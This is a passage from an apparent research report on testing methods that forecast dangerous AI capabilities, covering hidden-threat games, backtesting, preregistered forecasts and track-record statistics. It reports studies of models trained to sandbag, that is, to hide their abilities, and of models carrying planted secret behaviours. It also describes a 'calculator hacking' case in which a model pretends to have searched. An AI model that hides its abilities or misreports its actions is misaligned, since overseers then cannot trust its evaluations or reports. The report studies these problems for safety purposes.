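General preparation depends much less on a complete list of threats than if-then commitments do, but it still depends on which scenarios people imagine. The US government once used 15 scenarios for a similar exercise, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting plans. Deliberately varying the scenarios reduces this bias, but only for features that somebody has thought to vary. Planners could test for the remaining bias by leaving out a whole class of threats, such as biological attacks, and checking whether plans based on the other three classes would have covered it.

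Preparation also costs money every year, whether or not a crisis comes, and some of the powers are dangerous in themselves. A government could abuse the power to shut down computing companies at short notice, and concentration of power is one of the four crises in the study. The main weakness of preparation is that it limits harm after the harm has begun, so it is of little use against a threat whose damage is done in hours or cannot be reversed.

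The pilot suggests that governments are least prepared for autonomy risk. Existing institutions could handle part of a biological attack or cyberattack without special preparation, but the researchers thought these institutions were much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated abilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

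## What evidence would show that a method works

Developers and governments could rely less on halts, tripwires and general preparation if they had a forecasting method they trusted. To trust a method, they would need evidence that it works on threats its users didn't know about, and that it can predict when AI systems will be able to exploit those threats before anyone knows the answer. Researchers have already run small versions of these tests, but mostly to find hidden behaviour in models rather than to predict new abilities.

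### Hiding a threat from the forecasters

One team can hide a class of threats from another and see whether the second team's method finds it:

1. A red team picks a class of threats, such as attacks on encryption, and confirms that a new model can carry them out.
2. A blue team, which doesn't know the class, applies its method to older models only. If it had the new model, the test would measure how well it searches, not how well it forecasts.
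3. The blue team states which kinds of ability it expects, when, and with what probability.
4. A referee compares these answers with what the new model can do.

Some rounds should contain no hidden ability, so that the referee can count false alarms.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used similar rules to test whether evaluators can tell when a model is hiding its abilities. The red team prepared two models that hid their abilities and three harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each of the two was hiding abilities, and no more than 50% confident that any decoy was. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 of the five models correctly on average. The blue team classified one correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 hours in which it could also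 train the models.

Some other techniques looked promising after the game, but Taylor and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence because they knew the answers by then. They also warn that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation, and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded up to 87% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples. Because the score depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted, a method could do well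 on planted threats and badly on abilities that arise naturally.

These models have hidden behaviours rather than hidden abilities, but organisers could adapt the idea, for example by teaching a model to exploit flaws in an invented programming language, a skill that would be useless to criminals. They would also have to give the blue team the same access that real evaluators have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an earlier game in which several teams discovered a model's hidden objective, but the team without access to the training data failed.

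A good score would show only that a method finds the kinds of threat people already know about. The red team can't hide a threat that no human has thought of, so the test never includes one. If such threats are harder to predict than known ones, the score will overstate how well the method predicts them, by an unknown amount. A blue team that uses a language model has a further advantage, because the model has probably read about the hidden threat.

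Organisers could roughly gauge this bias by grouping the hidden threats by obscurity. Suppose a method found 90% of the threats described in textbooks, 60% of those known only to specialists and 20% of those discovered in the past year. Its users should then expect it to do very badly on threats that nobody has thought of. Similar scores for all three groups would be more encouraging, although they wouldn't prove that the method works on those threats.

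### Testing a method on the past

A backtest tests a method against history instead of a red team. Researchers give the method only the information available at a past date and check whether it would have flagged an ability that later surprised people. For example, they could give it everything public in June 2025 and see whether it would have predicted that models would find weaknesses in ciphers within about a year.

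A method can be tested by comparing its predictions with old human forecasts. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022, and it scored 50.3%. A method that predicted 30% from the same information would still have been wrong, but closer than the forecasters.

Hindsight can distort these tests. Researchers who ask only about surprises that happened can't count false alarms, so they also need to ask about abilities that seemed just as likely at the time but never appeared. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many questions written from later news reports were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Asking whether a model will break the HAWK signature method by July 2026 has the same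 problem, since hardly anyone would have thought to ask that a year earlier.

Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's Institute of Virology still featured prominently. *Hindcast* (2026) avoids some of this leakage by searching a fixed archive of monthly Reddit snapshots and blocking everything posted after the forecast date. But an archive can't remove what a language model learned about later events in training.

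This matters most for the very cases that a backtest is meant to study. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leaked knowledge as a pull on the forecast towards the true outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is how strongly leakage pulls the forecast toward the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This pull multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². Suppose a model without leakage would have given a new ability a 10% chance, and the ability appeared. The squared error would be 0.81. With w = 0.5, the forecast rises to 55% and the error falls to about 0.20, a reduction of three quarters. If the forecast without leakage had been 90%, the error would have been only 0.01, and leakage could hardly have improved it. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on events that surprised people.

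Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model also legitimately knows more about the period just before its data ends. Four of five leading models failed a version of the check on questions whose answers they could not have memorised. A better check is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data ends before the events.

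People designing a method today have the same problem, because they know that hacking ability jumped unexpectedly in April 2026 and might choose whichever measure would have caught it. It is fairer to test methods published before the jump, without changing them. Apollo's forecasts from February 2025 qualify, and they predicted slower progress in hacking than occurred.

A backtest should also cover a period in which developers changed how they train models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined a method in which AI judges estimate a model's ability by comparing its work with that of other models. The method generally worked on more capable models, but judges that predated reasoning models underestimated how good the reasoning models of early 2025 were at maths, a weakness that a backtest ending in 2024 would have missed.

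### Registering forecasts before each model

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard for testing a forecasting method is to forecast events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results. For dangerous capabilities, forecasters should send their predictions to an independent registry before developers start training the model, since a model can be dangerous before its release. Each forecast should name the ability or broad kind of ability, the test that will measure it, how hard evaluators will try to elicit it, the expected date and the probability. Developers should register their list of threats at the same time, because otherwise nobody can later prove that a threat was missing from it.

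Scorers can then measure the lead time from the registration date to the first success on the test. To count misses and false alarms, they also need to decide in advance what probability counts as a warning. They can check calibration from the probabilities without such a rule.

A forecast about misuse in the registry should also define success by specifying how much more people must achieve with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that testers usually stop once a model produces harmful content and rarely check what people could have done with an ordinary web search.

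OpenAI has run the closest thing to a pilot, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They checked the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and used the rates of known kinds to predict what would happen after release.

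Before GPT-5.4 was released, researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, along with the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. After the release, they checked whether their list had missed anything important, whether each rate had moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. Few other forecasts have been checked for missing kinds of misbehaviour.

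Over three releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The method's worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

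Registration let readers see how the analysis had changed. Williams and colleagues improved the method after the release, but before looking at the outcomes, and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. After the corrections, the method seemed slightly worse than assuming no change, rather than slightly better.

Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 real replies and found no new kind of misbehaviour, as they had predicted. This conclusion assumes that the check would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Their test on calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, showed that the method would have found it before release, but they ran the test after they knew about the behaviour.

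The pilot also tested an easier prediction than whether a model could exploit an unlisted threat. It predicted how a finished model would behave in ordinary use one to three weeks after release, rather than what a future model could do if someone pushed it to its limits. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it would also probably miss very rare disasters.

### How long a track record takes

A method can get several forecasts right by luck. If it misses a share p of new dangerous capabilities, and the cases are independent, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below p, evaluators need enough successes in a row to push that chance below 5%. For a miss rate of 5%, 59 successes are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

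The four ChatGPT models that Williams and colleagues studied came out between August 2025 and March 2026, a rate of about five a year. The last column shows how long a perfect record would take at that rate, if each release provided one case:

| Miss rate that evaluators want to rule out | Successes needed in a row | Time at five cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 12 years |
| 10% or more | 29 | 6 years |
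| 20% or more | 14 | 3 years |
| 39% or more | 6 | 1 year |

So a method with a perfect first year could still miss more than a third of new dangers. A single miss would raise the number of cases needed to meet the 5% standard from 59 to 93.

Even these times are optimistic, because a release counts towards the miss rate only if it introduces something new to catch. Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the four releases. If new dangerous capabilities were equally rare, 14 successes would take about 11 years.

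Forecasting many abilities for each model would help, but by less than the number of forecasts suggests, because general progress tends to raise all the abilities together. Suppose each release brought 20 new abilities, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.3. By a standard approximation, they would count as 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three independent cases. Evaluators would then need 20 releases, or four years, to reach 59 independent cases. Pooling results from several companies has the same limitation, since their models often improve for the same reasons.

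Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can build such a record in time, and these figures support that doubt, at least if forecasters have to wait for new frontier models. Evaluators could aim only to rule out a 20% miss rate, but the method could then still miss almost one danger in five, which would make it unsafe to rely on alone. The method and the way developers train models would also have to stay much the same throughout, or the earlier successes would be weak evidence that the next forecast is right.

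### Getting more cases from small models

Researchers can collect cases much faster by training many small models. They would save frequent checkpoints from each run, test a wide range of abilities and record the order in which the abilities appeared. If one ability came before another in all of 59 independent runs, they could be 95% confident that the order fails less than 5% of the time for models trained that way.

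Testing a method also requires runs in which the later ability cannot form, as in Howe's experiments, to find out how often the supposed warning sign appears anyway. Existing public checkpoints can't replace such a collection of runs, because they usually include only one run for each combination of settings.

To make this a test for unlisted threats, researchers could combine it with the hidden-threat game. A red team would train 100 small models, with a random half set up so that they could learn a secret skill. A blue team would monitor all 100 without knowing the skill, and predict which models would gain it and when. Within weeks, researchers would have a miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of lead times. As far as the published work shows, nobody has run this experiment on an ability the forecasters didn't know about.

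The red team should use many different skills, because 50 successes on one skill would show only that the method can predict that skill. The results also might not carry over to large models. But a method that failed on small models would be hard to trust on large ones, so the experiment could at least rule out bad methods with little compute.

### What developers would have to publish

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve soon. It also calls for independent teams to try to break influential forecasting models, and for developers to report test results in a standard format that protects private information.

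Scoring forecasts of dangerous capabilities would require more data than most developers publish:

- the list of threats they considered before training each model;
- the approximate effective compute and any major changes in training;
- the results of every dangerous capability test, including failures, with the tools and token limits used;
- results for models that they use internally but never release;
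- the date on which they first noticed each new ability.

Without the internal models, forecasters could get credit for predicting an ability that already existed. Without the failures, nobody could count false alarms.

Public data can replace some private data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Outsiders could therefore run a rougher version of the test, but there is no public substitute for the results of a secret model's hacking tests.

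Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to share data on how much AI is automating their research, because of competition and the possible effects on regulation and their reputation. The same concerns apply to test results. A company that publishes a high probability of a dangerous capability may attract regulators, while a less honest competitor does not. A reporting rule for all developers would reduce this disadvantage.

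Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing a forecast would be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold an assumption if publishing it could alert malicious people to new threat vectors. If a developer published a precise forecast that its next model will be able to exploit an overlooked weakness in water systems, criminals could learn where to look.

Forecasters could instead deposit the full text of a forecast with a government institute and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. They should add random text before hashing so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing. The registry would have to number every sealed forecast and eventually have independent reviewers score all of them. Otherwise, a forecaster could submit ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the correct one.

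A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If a warning leads a developer to add safeguards, scorers can still check whether the model has the predicted ability by testing it without them. But if the developer decides not to train the model, nobody will know whether the warning was right. The track record could therefore be missing the most useful forecasts.
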